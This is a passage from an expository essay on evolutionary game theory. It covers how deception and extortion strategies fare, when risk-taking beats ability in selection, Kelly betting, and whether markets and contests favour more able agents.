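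The evidence for that is thin, though. Among free-ranging animals, the estimated effect of neocortex ratio is so uncertain that it could be zero or large. McNally and Jackson warn that the records of deception are almost all anecdotes, open to conscious and unconscious bias, and they regard their analysis as initial support for the hypothesis. They also recorded each kind of cooperation only as present or absent, so their data don't show how often it happens. The prediction depends on detection improving when deceivers become common, and a comparison between species can't show whether it does.

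Human deception may also have other roots. Moser, Buckner and colleagues (2023), in *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche*, searched ethnographic records of 326 societies for hunters who lure or deceive their prey, and found them in 145. A Chukchi hunter in Siberia, for example, wears a sealskin hat and scratches the ice with a seal's claws until he is close enough to throw a harpoon. This deception doesn't require conditional cooperators, because the hunter doesn't rely on the seal's cooperation. It is also part of hunting well, so cunning and skill at the task are hard to tell apart here.

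### When deception takes intelligence

The tactical deceivers above take a fixed loss and are no cleverer than anyone else. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019), the ability to deceive evolves. Each agent has its own preferences and a cognitive level of 1, 2, 3 or higher. Level 1 requires nothing extra, but each higher level takes more energy for the brain or more time away from learning other skills. If it takes time, a high level is quite different from general intelligence, because the agent develops its other abilities less.

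In this model, when agents of different levels meet, the one with the higher level has some chance of deceiving the other. The deceiver knows its victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim then chooses its best reply to that false belief. If the deception fails, or if both agents have the same level, they see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium. Selection favours agents with high material payoffs after a deduction for their cognition, whether or not they get what they prefer.

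An outcome is efficient if it gives the two players the highest possible total payoff, as mutual cooperation does in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose everyone is at level 1, behaves efficiently and earns R. A newcomer at level n pays k for its cognition and succeeds in deceiving the others with probability q. When it succeeds, it deviates from the efficient behaviour and gains g. When it fails, it behaves like everyone else. Its average payoff is

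R + qg − k,

which is no higher than R if g is at most k/q. Heller and Mohlin call the lowest value of k/q at any level the effective cost of deception. Efficient behaviour is stable if the gain from deviating is no greater than this cost.

Take the cooperation game above with b = 1.5 and c = 0.5, where defecting against a cooperator gains 0.5. Suppose level 2 lowers an agent's payoff by 0.3 and lets it deceive half the time, while level 3 lowers it by 0.36 and lets it deceive 90% of the time. For level 2, k/q is 0.6, which exceeds the 0.5 gain, so a newcomer at that level can't spread. For level 3 it is 0.4, so a newcomer comes out 0.09 ahead and cooperation is unstable. A population that resists mediocre deceivers may therefore still be invaded by excellent ones.

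A deceiver that knows when it has failed is also much more dangerous than one that cheats regardless. If hiding reduces the deceiver's payoff by 0.1, McNally and Jackson's deceivers must escape notice two thirds of the time, because they lose their partner's cooperation whenever they fail. Heller and Mohlin's deceivers cooperate when they fail, so with the same reduction they need to succeed just over one time in five.

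Heller and Mohlin prove that in this model, every stable population behaves efficiently in games without ties between payoffs, however little the ability to deceive reduces a player's payoff. If a population behaves inefficiently, newcomers can treat everyone else as the population does but recognise one another and cooperate among themselves. They then earn more and spread. If players can also punish, by choosing an action that keeps the other's payoff below the efficient one, everyone in a stable population is at level 1, because a higher level would reduce a player's payoff for an ability it couldn't use.

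Such games have no stable state if the gain from deviating exceeds the effective cost of deception. Heller and Mohlin suspect, but have not proved, that populations then cycle between naive cooperation and a state in which agents have different cognitive levels and behave inefficiently.

The case for cooperation also depends heavily on transparency. If agents that aren't deceiving each other see each other's preferences only some of the time, cooperation in this model's prisoner's dilemma is unstable, however much agents must give up to deceive.

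Different cognitive levels can coexist when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in rock-paper-scissors. In one of Heller and Mohlin's examples, a win adds 1 to a player's payoff, a loss subtracts 1, and players of equal level average zero against each other. Level-2 players always deceive and beat level-1 players, but their extra cognition subtracts 1 from their payoff. Suppose a quarter of the population is at level 1. These players lose to level-2 players three quarters of the time, so they average −0.75. Level-2 players beat level-1 players a quarter of the time, which adds 0.25, but after subtracting 1 for cognition they also average −0.75. Neither group can replace the other, and everyone would be better off if nobody had learned to deceive. Small changes to the payoffs that break the ties would end this coexistence, but real agents play many different games, which Heller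 and Mohlin think may help different levels to persist.

### Extortion without lies

An agent can also exploit others openly. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found strategies that guarantee a player more than its fair share in a long series of prisoner's dilemmas. In each game, players usually get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

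Call whatever a player earns above 1 its surplus, and suppose an extortioner wants three times its opponent's surplus. It has to remember only the last round. The gap in this table is the extortioner's surplus in that round minus three times the opponent's:

| Last round | Extortioner's surplus | Opponent's surplus | Gap | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
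| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the gap divided by 26, plus 1 if the extortioner cooperated in the last round. Each round therefore changes the extortioner's chance of cooperating by 1/26 of the gap. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) uses this kind of reasoning to give a simple proof that extortion works. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, so over a long game the changes must average out to zero. The average gap must therefore also be zero, whatever the opponent does, which makes the extortioner's surplus three times the opponent's.

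The opponent does best by always cooperating. The extortioner then earns 3.73, more than either player would get from mutual cooperation, while the opponent earns 1.91. Defecting in protest lowers both players' scores. Press and Dyson also prove that a longer memory gives the opponent no advantage within a single match.

Understanding the other player may help against extortion. Press and Dyson contrast "evolutionary" players, who adjust their behaviour to raise their own score, with players who have a theory of mind and see the opponent as someone who might change. In their numerical experiments, evolutionary players ended up giving the extortioner its maximum score. A player with a theory of mind can refuse to cooperate in the hope of a better offer, but refusing achieves nothing if the extortioner has set its strategy and will not revise it. Extortion succeeds here through commitment,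 and takes very little intelligence once someone has worked out the four probabilities.

### Winning every match and losing the population

Evolution depends on how a strategy does against everyone it meets, including copies of itself. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, tested a close relative of extortion, a coercive strategy that holds any opponent's average payoff at 2. Its rival was Pavlov, which repeats its last move if that earned 3 or 5 and otherwise switches. These are the average payoffs:

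| Player | Against a coercive player | Against a Pavlov player |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive | 2 | 2.45 |
| Pavlov | 2 | 3 |

The coercive player beats Pavlov in every match, by 2.45 to 2. But both score 2 against coercive players, and Pavlov scores higher than the coercive player against Pavlov opponents, because two Pavlov players cooperate. In a large population, Pavlov therefore has the higher average payoff in any mixture of the two, and the coercive players die out. Adami and Hintze's simulations with 1,024 agents gave the same result.

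Extortioners do even worse with each other. If each insists on three times the other's surplus, neither can get any surplus, and both earn 1. A player that always cooperates would earn 1.91 among them, so it can spread. Like the tactical deceivers, extortioners do well only while there are others to exploit.

Coercive players could avoid this problem by cooperating when they recognise their own kind. Adami and Hintze calculate that they would then drive out unconditional defectors if they started with more than 20% of the population. If the defectors also recognise and cooperate with their own kind, the coercive players need more than 69%. Rivals can also copy whatever sign coercive players use to recognise each other, so Adami and Hintze expect any such advantage to be short-lived.

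A long memory has a benefit in a population that it lacks in a single match, because it lets a player recognise its own kind by how they play. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, calculated the evolutionary prospects of every pair among 164 strategies. Sophisticated strategies with long memories outperformed many that do well in two-player contests. The best invaders were strategies that the researchers had trained to maximise their total payoff. The strategies that best resisted invasion used a "handshake", a series of opening moves that let them recognise each other.

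### What population size changes

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied the reverse of extortion. A generous player cooperates fully with a cooperative partner, and if cooperation breaks down, it accepts the larger share of the loss. Its strategy guarantees that

opponent's loss = χ × own loss,

where both losses are relative to the payoff from full cooperation and χ is between 0 and 1. With χ = 0.6, a generous player that earns 1 less than it would from full cooperation has an opponent that earns 0.6 less. A generous player never earns more than its opponent.

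Even so, generosity can hold its own. When selection is weak, a generous strategy of this kind is robust in a population of N players if

χ ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1).

A strategy is robust if any newcomer's chance of taking over a population of N players is at most 1/N, the chance it would have if it were neither better nor worse. For a generous strategy to be robust, a defector must lose at least a certain fraction of what the generous player loses. That fraction is 1 with two players, so no generous strategy is robust. It falls to 0.8 with three players and 0.58 with ten, and approaches 0.5 in very large populations. Stewart and Plotkin simulated populations that could evolve any strategy that remembers one round. All but the smallest populations spent far more time near robust generous strategies than expected by chance, sometimes more than 100 times as much.

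Adami and Hintze's payoffs show why population size matters. In a population of one coercive player and one Pavlov player, the coercive player leads by 2.45 to 2. If a second Pavlov player joins, each Pavlov player earns 2 from the coercive player and 3 from the other Pavlov player. Their average of 2.5 is higher than the coercive player's 2.45. In a population of ten with one coercive player, the Pavlov players average 2.89. Beating each partner is therefore of little help when there are many rivals who cooperate with each other.

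Greedier extortioners can hold out in somewhat larger groups. Hilbe and colleagues found that when an extortioner demanding χ times its opponent's surplus (χ > 1) competes directly with Pavlov, Pavlov earns more once the population exceeds 1 + χ. When any strategy that remembers one round could appear, extortion had good prospects only in populations of up to about ten. In larger populations, it could still help cooperation get started. Extortioners do as well as unconditional defectors when few other strategies are present, so they can replace the defectors by chance, and Pavlov can then replace the extortioners.

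When two candidates compete for a promotion, each gains by hurting the other's chances, much as in a very small population. Larger populations can have the same problem if their members care about rank. Song and colleagues cite earlier work by Sarkadi and Lewis on their deception game, which found that deception becomes evolutionarily stable only when agents care about doing better than others, not just about their own payoffs.

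Extortion can also succeed in large populations if the exploiters and the exploited belong to separate groups, such as sellers and buyers. Sellers who extort buyers don't have to play against each other, so extortion keeps working as it spreads among sellers. Hilbe and colleagues simulated host animals and the smaller organisms living inside them. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the hosts evolved more slowly, they became extortioners and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. Adapting quickly was a disadvantage because the faster group kept switching to whatever scored best at the moment, which was to cooperate with an extortioner that wouldn't change its strategy.

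These results depend on which strategies are present. Knight, Harper and colleagues point out in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2024) that most studies of extortion and related strategies test one strategy in one setting. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies* (2024), Glynatsi, Knight and Harper ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found that none did well in every kind of tournament.

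### Extortion against people

Extortion depends on opponents giving in, and people often refuse to. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), participants faced either an extortionate or a generous opponent. The extortioners beat every person they played but earned less than the generous players. Participants punished extortion by not cooperating fully, which cost them money but cost the extortioner more.

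Another experiment, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found the opposite when the game lasted long enough and participants knew they were playing a computer. Participants eventually cooperated with extortionate programs about as much as with generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs had a higher average score than mutual cooperation would have given them. This fits Press and Dyson's account, since there is little point in punishing an opponent that can't learn from it.

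How people are paid also matters. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extortioners held out against punishment when being more competitive earned a bonus. Such a bonus brings back the incentives of a very small population, where an agent can gain by lowering its own payoff if it lowers its rival's even more.

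## When does taking more risk beat being more able?

A gambler accepts a less certain result, and often a lower average one, for a chance at something much better, whereas an extortioner accepts a lower payoff to finish ahead of its partner. Whether gambling beats being more able depends largely on how high a threshold agents must reach and how long they must keep reaching it.

### One round with a fixed cut-off

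Suppose an employer tests applicants once and hires everyone who scores above a cut-off. Half the applicants are skilled. Their scores average 1, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The other half are gamblers, who average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Ability here just means a higher average score. If both sets of scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, these are the results:

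| Cut-off | Skilled who pass | Gamblers who pass | Gamblers' share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 50% | 37% |
| 1 | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| 2 | 16% | 16% | 50% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 94% |

At a cut-off of 1, about 62% of those who pass are skilled. At 2, both kinds of applicant must score one standard deviation above their own average, so they are equally likely to pass. At 3, three quarters of those who pass are gamblers.

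The same reasoning gives the crossover for any two groups. Let the skilled have average μ_S and standard deviation σ_S, and the gamblers a lower average μ_G and a larger standard deviation σ_G. Their chances are equal when the cut-off c is the same number of standard deviations above both averages:

(c − μ_S)/σ_S = (c − μ_G)/σ_G

Solving for c gives

c = μ_S + σ_S × (μ_S − μ_G)/(σ_G − σ_S).

The last term is always positive, so the crossover is always above the skilled group's average. If the cut-off lets at least half of the skilled through, they have the better chance, however widely the gamblers' scores vary. How far the crossover lies above that average depends on the gap in ability relative to the gap in spread. If the gamblers' standard deviation rises to 3, the crossover falls to 1.5, a score that 31% of the skilled exceed. If the standard deviation stays at 2 but the skilled average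 2 instead of 1, the crossover rises to 4, which only 2.3% of them exceed.

When only the best score wins, the cut-off is the best rival's score, which rises with the number of rivals. *Exploration and exploitation* (March, 1991) simulated one organisation competing against identical rivals. Against a single rival, a higher average always gives a better than even chance of winning, whatever the spread. Spread matters more as the number of rivals grows, and in the limit the average is irrelevant. With the numbers above, a lone gambler comes first 33% of the time against one skilled rival, 11% against ten, and 4.3% against 100. A contestant just like its rivals would come first 50%, 9% and 1% of the time. The result is more complicated when contestants choose their risk in response to each other.

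According to March, learning standard methods usually raises an organisation's average performance and makes it more reliable. If this learning prevents only bad results, the organisation is less likely to come last and no less likely to come first. But if it also prevents some exceptionally good results, the organisation can become better at its work and still be less likely to come first.

### How able are the top scorers?

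Applicants with good scores are more likely to be skilled than those with extremely high ones, so the employer would do better to hire from the first group. The share of applicants who are skilled is highest, at 70%, among those who score about 1.3. It falls to 45% among those who score 3 and 14% among those who score 4.

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu found a similar pattern in a 2012 model in which nobody chooses to gamble. An agent's performance depends on its merit and on how strongly early luck reinforces itself, as when a song that happens to get attention attracts more. Liu and Tsay explain in *A normative theory of luck* (2023) that the strength of reinforcement varies more than merit in this model, so the very top places tend to go to agents whose early luck was strongly reinforced, while the agents just below them have the highest expected merit.

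Liu and Tsay illustrate this with 8,297 acts in the American Billboard singles chart between 1980 and 2008. After a top-20 hit, an act's next single reached no higher than 40 to 45 on average. Acts that reached positions 22 to 30 were predicted to do best with their next single. Record labels therefore have good reason to be wary of signing an act after one big hit, but the result is weaker evidence about talent, because luck and fashion also affect the next single.

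Top performers are not always suspect, either. Denrell and Liu concluded that this depends on whether skill can produce an extreme result or luck is required. If the gamblers' scores in the employer's test had the same spread as those of the skilled, 94% of the people scoring above 3 would be skilled, instead of 25%.

### When results compound

A gambler who loses half its money has only half as much to bet next time, whereas a score on one test does not affect the next test. Suppose an agent can bet repeatedly on a coin that has a 60% chance of landing heads. If it bets on heads, it gains the amount it staked when it wins and loses that amount when it loses. The expected gain is 20% of the stake, so betting more raises the agent's expected wealth.

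Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, showed why an agent should not bet everything. Staking the whole amount every time maximises expected wealth, but one loss is enough to leave the agent with nothing, and sooner or later that loss will come. Suppose instead that it stakes the same fraction f of its wealth each time. After W wins and L losses, it has

(1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L

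times what it started with. The order of wins and losses makes no difference, but a large stake turns an equal number of them into a large loss. One win and one loss leave 96% of the original wealth with a stake of 20%, and 75% with a stake of 50%.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If p is the chance of winning, the average growth in log wealth per round approaches

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

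This is highest when its slope, p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f), is zero, which gives f = 2p − 1. For the 60% coin, the best stake is 20%. This is the Kelly rule for even-money bets. The table shows what different stakes do to $25 over 300 rounds, ignoring the fact that nobody can bet a fraction of a cent:

| Stake | Log growth per round | Average final wealth | Median final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
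| 10% | 1.5% | $9,500 | $2,280 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $3.2 million | $10,500 |
| 40% | −0.2% | $266 billion | $12 |
| 50% | −3.4% | $65 trillion | a tenth of a cent |

A very small number of extremely lucky runs make the averages enormous. *On Pareto theory of circulation of elites* (Pérez Marco, 2014) proves that even when every bet is favourable, there is always a stake above which ruin is almost certain in the long run. Here that stake is about 39%.

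Ability can be represented in this game as a better chance of winning each bet. A less able agent that wins 55% of the time should stake 10% of its wealth, which then grows by about 0.5% a round in the long run. The 60% agent's best stake is 20%, and its wealth then grows four times as fast. But if it stakes more than about 37%, its wealth grows more slowly than the less able agent's does at 10%. If the less able agent stakes 20%, its wealth shrinks slightly. A more able agent can therefore safely take more risk, but an agent that overestimates its ability will take too much.

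Kelly also showed that if the game never ends, an agent using the best stake will eventually get ahead of one using any other fixed stake, and stay ahead. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) gives a stronger result, that the ratio of the first agent's wealth to the second's grows without limit. Some bettors prefer to stake less than the Kelly fraction, a practice that *Optimal Betting* (2025) calls fractional Kelly. This is attractive because half the Kelly stake keeps about three quarters of the growth, as the table shows.

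The Kelly bettor's eventual lead can take a long time to appear, though. Suppose 100 agents stake 20% of their money each round, which is the Kelly bet, and another 100 stake 50%, each on its own coin that wins 60% of the time. After ten rounds, an agent that stakes 50% has a 17% chance of having won at least eight times, which gives it at least 6.4 times its starting money. An agent that stakes 20% has only 6.2 times its starting money even if it wins every round. The top 17 or so places will therefore probably all go to agents that stake 50%, although the typical one has lost 29% of its money and the typical Kelly bettor has gained 22%. The chance that a given agent staking 50% is ahead of the typical Kelly bettor is 38% after ten rounds, 18% after 100 and 4% after 300.

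The agents themselves can care more about rank than growth. Lo, Orr and Zhang (2018) found that when investors maximise their wealth relative to others, the Kelly rule is best only under certain conditions, and that how far they should depart from it depends on their initial relative wealth.

### How people bet on a favourable coin

Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin with a 60% chance of landing heads. Most were students of economics and finance or young finance professionals. They were told the odds and kept whatever they had at the end, up to $250. In simulations, betting a constant fraction of between 10% and 20% of the current balance on each flip had a 95% chance of reaching this cap.

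Only 21% of the participants ended at or near the cap, and 28% finished with less than $2. Eighteen people staked their whole balance on a single flip. Forty-one bet on tails at least once, and those who often bet on tails were more likely to do so after a run of heads. The average stake was a sensible 15%, but most people's stakes varied erratically, and some participants raised theirs after losing. Only five had heard of the Kelly rule, and two of those played poorly.

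This suggests that training in finance does not by itself teach people to size a bet, although the experiment did not measure intelligence. Participants also could lose only the money the researchers had just given them, so some may have been playing for fun.

Pérez Marco goes much further and argues that people generally stake more than the ruinous fraction. He thinks this explains the economist Vilfredo Pareto's observation that rich elites never last, because families that grow rich by betting too much eventually lose their fortunes the same way. His mathematics does show that such overbetting would ruin them, but his evidence that people overbet is mostly remarks by Keynes and other writers. Haghani and Dewey's participants don't fit his claim very well, since on average they staked less than the Kelly fraction and their trouble was that they bet inconsistently.

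The cap also made large stakes less dangerous. Players who staked 40% every time would lose money in the long run, but in Haghani and Dewey's simulations about 70% of them reached $250, because they stopped when they got there. Stakes that are too large for long-run play can therefore be reasonable when a player only needs to reach a fixed target once.

### Do markets favour accurate traders?

Traders in a market also bet over and over, but they bet against each other, so their bets change the odds. Milton Friedman and other economists argued that this competition favours rational agents, because traders with accurate beliefs would take money from those with inaccurate ones until the accurate traders owned nearly everything.

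De Long, Shleifer and colleagues challenged this argument in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991). Their "noise traders" misjudge how much returns vary and take too much risk. As long as these traders don't affect prices, they can earn higher expected returns than rational traders with similar risk aversion. They can also come to own most of the wealth with probability close to one, even though they spend more.

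The Kelly rule helps explain how a mistake can benefit a trader. A rational trader who dislikes risk may prefer to stake only 5% on the 60% coin, which gives log growth of 0.9% a round. A trader who dislikes risk just as much but underestimates it may stake 15% and grow at 1.9%. The second trader takes more risk than it would if it understood the odds, but its error moves its stake closer to the one that gives the fastest growth. A larger error could push it past the ruinous stake.

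Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, criticize this model because its prices are fixed from outside, so the traders are not really trading with each other. If overconfident traders came to own most of the market, prices would reflect their errors, and rational traders might profit from those errors.

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save and showed that, among equally patient traders, those who make accurate predictions prosper and drive out the others. Equally patient traders have the same discount factor, the weight a trader gives to consumption in the next period compared with this one. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved a more general result for complete markets, where traders can buy, for every possible future event, an asset that pays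 out if it happens. If the total amount of goods in the economy stays within limits, only beliefs and discount factors determine who survives, and willingness to take risks makes no difference.

A small market illustrates why accuracy wins. Suppose one asset pays out if the 60% coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. One trader correctly believes that the chance of heads is 60%, and the other believes it is 80%. Each divides its savings between the two assets in proportion to its beliefs. This is Kelly's rule for such a market, and he noted with an exclamation mark that a gambler following it ignores the posted odds. Whatever the prices are, heads multiplies the accurate trader's wealth relative to the other's by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.2, or 2. The average log change is

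0.6 × ln 0.75 + 0.4 × ln 2 ≈ 0.105,

so the accurate trader pulls ahead by about 10.5% a round in log terms. It does so even though the overconfident trader gains ground in 60% of rounds and, if they start equal, has a 17% chance of being ahead after ten.

A difference in saving rates can reverse this. If the accurate trader saves 85% of its wealth each round and the overconfident trader saves 95%, the accurate trader's relative wealth is also multiplied by 0.85/0.95 each round. That lowers its log growth by 0.111, slightly more than accuracy adds, so the overconfident trader eventually owns nearly all the wealth.

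In these results, traders do well by being right about the market at hand, which is narrower than general intelligence. Blume and Easley also compared traders who learn by Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each hypothesis as evidence arrives. Learners whose hypotheses include the truth do better than comparable traders who don't learn this way, but among these learners, those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate have an advantage. An open-minded trader can therefore lose to one who started with a narrower theory and happened to be right, as the lucky "dumb" players in Stahl's model were. In later work on asset prices, Blume and Easley showed that the earlier conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient.

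Markets are rarely complete. For example, no asset pays out specifically if a particular worker's skills become obsolete. Blume and Easley found that in incomplete markets, traders with accurate beliefs may fail to survive. If optimists push up the price of an asset, rational traders may spend more now and save less. That is their best choice at that price, but it slowly shifts wealth to the optimists. According to the 2007 survey, Sandroni found that traders with accurate beliefs and Kelly-like preferences still have an advantage in incomplete markets.

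Accuracy may also be expensive. The same survey describes a model in which some traders pay for information and the uninformed traders still survive. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* notes that several traders with opposite biases can be more accurate together than the best of them alone, an advantage the market loses if it selects only the most accurate trader.

### Repeated tests and lasting luck

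More rounds help the able only if the selector uses the results well. If the employer repeats its test and dismisses anyone who falls below the cut-off even once, the repetition strengthens the advantage of whichever group the cut-off already favours. When luck is independent each time, three rounds with a cut-off of 1 raise the skilled share of the survivors from 62% to 81%, while three rounds with a cut-off of 3 raise the gamblers' share from 75% to 96%.

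Averaging the scores works better. With one test, a cut-off of 2 selects the top 16% of applicants, half of them gamblers. If the employer selects the top 16% by their average over four tests, about 73% of those selected are skilled. The share rises because averaging four scores halves the spread of each group's scores but leaves the difference in their ability unchanged.

None of this works if a firm's luck is the same every time, as when its results depend on a location it happened to choose early on. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms whose performance was the sum of skill and luck. Each firm was equally likely to have a skill of 0 or 1, and luck had the same distribution for both kinds of firm. In each period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%.

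When each firm kept the luck it drew at the start, the share of skilled firms kept rising if luck was normally distributed. If the distribution made extreme luck much more common, the share rose at first and then fell back towards 50%. After many periods, only firms with huge scores had survived, and one extra point of skill made little difference at that level. Selection still removed the worst performers every time, and average performance kept rising, but selection no longer favoured skilled firms. When firms drew new luck in each period, the skilled share rose under both distributions.

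### Final losses and who bears them

Averaging several tests assumes that an agent can survive a bad one. If a single bad result eliminates it, highly variable results can be fatal even when the average is excellent. Denrell and colleagues cite Levinthal and Posen, who argued that selection may work against firms that learn and adapt. These firms' experiments raise performance in the long run but make it more variable in the meantime, so the more intelligent approach is also the riskier one, and some firms fail before they benefit from it.

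Profit can conflict with survival in a similar way. Blume and Easley's survey describes a model by Dutta and Radner in which firms maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay their owners. Each firm keeps its reserves below a certain ceiling and pays out the rest, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. A firm that kept larger reserves would last longer but pay its owners less on average.

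Kelly gave the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. Because a loss this week doesn't reduce next week's stake, he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected gain each time. Kelly showed that he will eventually get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently.

Pooling can have much the same effect. Suppose an investor backs 1,000 agents that each stake half their money on their own 60% coin, and divides the total equally among them after every round. The pool grows by about 10% a round, although each agent would almost certainly be ruined if it played alone for long enough. The pool earns the average return because the winners' gains replace the losers' money before the next bet. If all 1,000 agents bet on the same flip, pooling doesn't help because they all win or lose together.

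Gambling can also pay because somebody else bears the losses. Suppose the untried method of the gambling seller in the city's market has a 40% chance of working and would then earn the seller 10. If the method fails, it causes a loss of 15, but the seller has only 4 to lose and the city has to bear the other 11. On average, the gamble loses 5 for the two of them together, but the seller gains

0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 4 = 1.6.

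A more able seller that could do the same work for a guaranteed profit of 1 would earn less on average than the gambling seller. If the city required a deposit of 15 from every bidder, the gambling seller would bear the whole loss and would lose 5 on average by bidding.

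## Does fiercer competition pick more able agents?

Competition becomes fiercer when more or better rivals compete for the same number of places, or when the process that picks winners responds more strongly to small differences in results. Economists find that a contest's selection efficiency, the probability that it picks an agent of high ability, sometimes falls as competition grows, even though both changes seem likely to favour ability.

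One reason is that contestants choose how much risk to take. In the employer's test, each applicant had a fixed spread of scores, but an employee who wants a promotion can pick a safe project or a risky one, and the better choice depends on the competition.

### When an able agent has to gamble

Suppose an able agent can play safe and always produce good work. Each of its less able rivals gambles on an outstanding result, which it achieves 20% of the time, and otherwise produces nothing useful. The able agent wins only if all the gambles fail, so its chance against k rivals is 0.8^k. It could also gamble, and would succeed 40% of the time. If a random draw settles ties, these are its chances of winning:

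| Rivals | Playing safe | Gambling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | 33% | 28% |
| 10 | 11% | 17% |

With seven or more rivals, the able agent does better by gambling. Against ten rivals, it is still about twice as likely to win as any one rival, but a less able agent wins 83% of the time. If no agent could gamble, the able agent would always win.

### More rivals and better rivals

In this example the rivals always gamble. In *Risk Taking in Selection Contests*, Hvide and Kristiansen (2000) let every contestant choose between gambling and playing safe. Each contestant is either able or less able and knows only its own type. Playing safe gives a less able contestant a fair result and an able one a good result. Gambling gives either type an outstanding result or a worthless one, and able contestants get the outstanding result more often. The contestant with the best result wins the only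 prize.

Suppose half of all potential contestants are able, and gambles succeed 25% of the time for able contestants and 20% of the time for the rest. With two contestants, a less able one that plays safe has a 25% chance of winning, because its rival must also be less able and it must then win the draw. Gambling would give it only a 20% chance, so it plays safe. An able contestant therefore wins unless both are less able, and selection efficiency is 75%.

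With three contestants, a less able one that plays safe wins only 8% of the time, because it needs both rivals to be less able too and must then win a three-way draw. It therefore now prefers to gamble. Able contestants still play safe, but they lose whenever a gamble succeeds, and selection efficiency falls to 66.5%. Hvide and Kristiansen print a lower figure, 48.5%, because their formula counts only two of the three ways to have exactly one able contestant, and only two of the three ways to have exactly two. The winning chances they calculate for each type in the same proof give 66.5%, so their conclusion still holds.

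In an extremely large contest, everyone gambles and there are always some who succeed. The winner is then a random successful gambler, who is an able agent 56% of the time, barely better than if a contestant were picked at random.

Better contestants can have the same effect as more contestants. With two contestants and the same gambles, the less able play safe as long as fewer than 60% of potential contestants are able. Above 60%, they are so likely to meet an able rival that they start to gamble, and selection efficiency drops from 84% to 74%. Efficiency returns to 84% only when the able share reaches about 72%.

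Hvide and Kristiansen explain both results by two opposing effects. If nobody changes strategy, a better pool makes an able winner more likely. But tougher competition leads contestants to take more risk, which makes the ranking less informative. They proved only that the second effect can outweigh the first, and with other parameter values it doesn't. Simulations with three levels of ability and a continuous range of results produced similar drops. These came from contestants of middling ability, who played safe when they expected to be the best and gambled when they expected a better rival.

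The model also assumes that the employer sees only the ranking. In the contest with three contestants, only the less able ever produce an outstanding result, so an employer who could see the results should again avoid the very top scorers. But contestants might soon learn this and hide part of an outstanding result. Hvide and Kristiansen give the example of fund managers, who could do this by inflating their trading costs.

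### When any fair gamble is possible

Contestants usually have more than two options. In *Less competition, more meritocracy?*, Fang and Noe (2018) let contestants choose any fair gamble, meaning any spread of scores that leaves their average unchanged and never goes below zero. A contestant with an average of 1 can score 1 every time, or score 10 one time in ten and zero otherwise. Because scores can't go below zero, a contestant who aims higher must fail more often. An earlier model by Hvide and Kristiansen used normally distributed scores with no limit on their spread. The less able chose an ever larger spread, and the winner was no more likely to be able than a contestant picked at random.

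In Fang and Noe's model, contestants are either strong or weak, and the strong have a higher average score. When competition is mild enough, weak contestants gamble only over low scores, trying to beat each other, and never outscore a strong contestant. When competition is fiercer, they gamble on high scores to try to beat the strong.

A weak contestant can always challenge strong ones by imitating them. If strong contestants average twice the score of weak ones, a weak contestant can copy a strong contestant's strategy half the time and score zero the other half. This keeps its average unchanged and gives it half a strong contestant's chance of winning. It concedes only if competing with other weak contestants gives it a better chance.

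Once the weak challenge, a contestant's chance of winning rises in proportion to its average score. Let r be the strong average divided by the weak average, and θ the probability that a contestant is strong. The probability that a winner is strong is then

θr/(θr + 1 − θ).

The number of contestants does not appear in this formula. Suppose that an employer has one post, that one potential applicant in ten is strong, and that the strong average five times as much as the weak. These are the chances of hiring a strong applicant:

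| Applicants | If the strong always beat the weak | With free choice of gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 19% |
| 4 | 34% | 34% |
| 5 | 41% | 36% |
| 10 | 65% | 36% |
| 50 | 99% | 36% |

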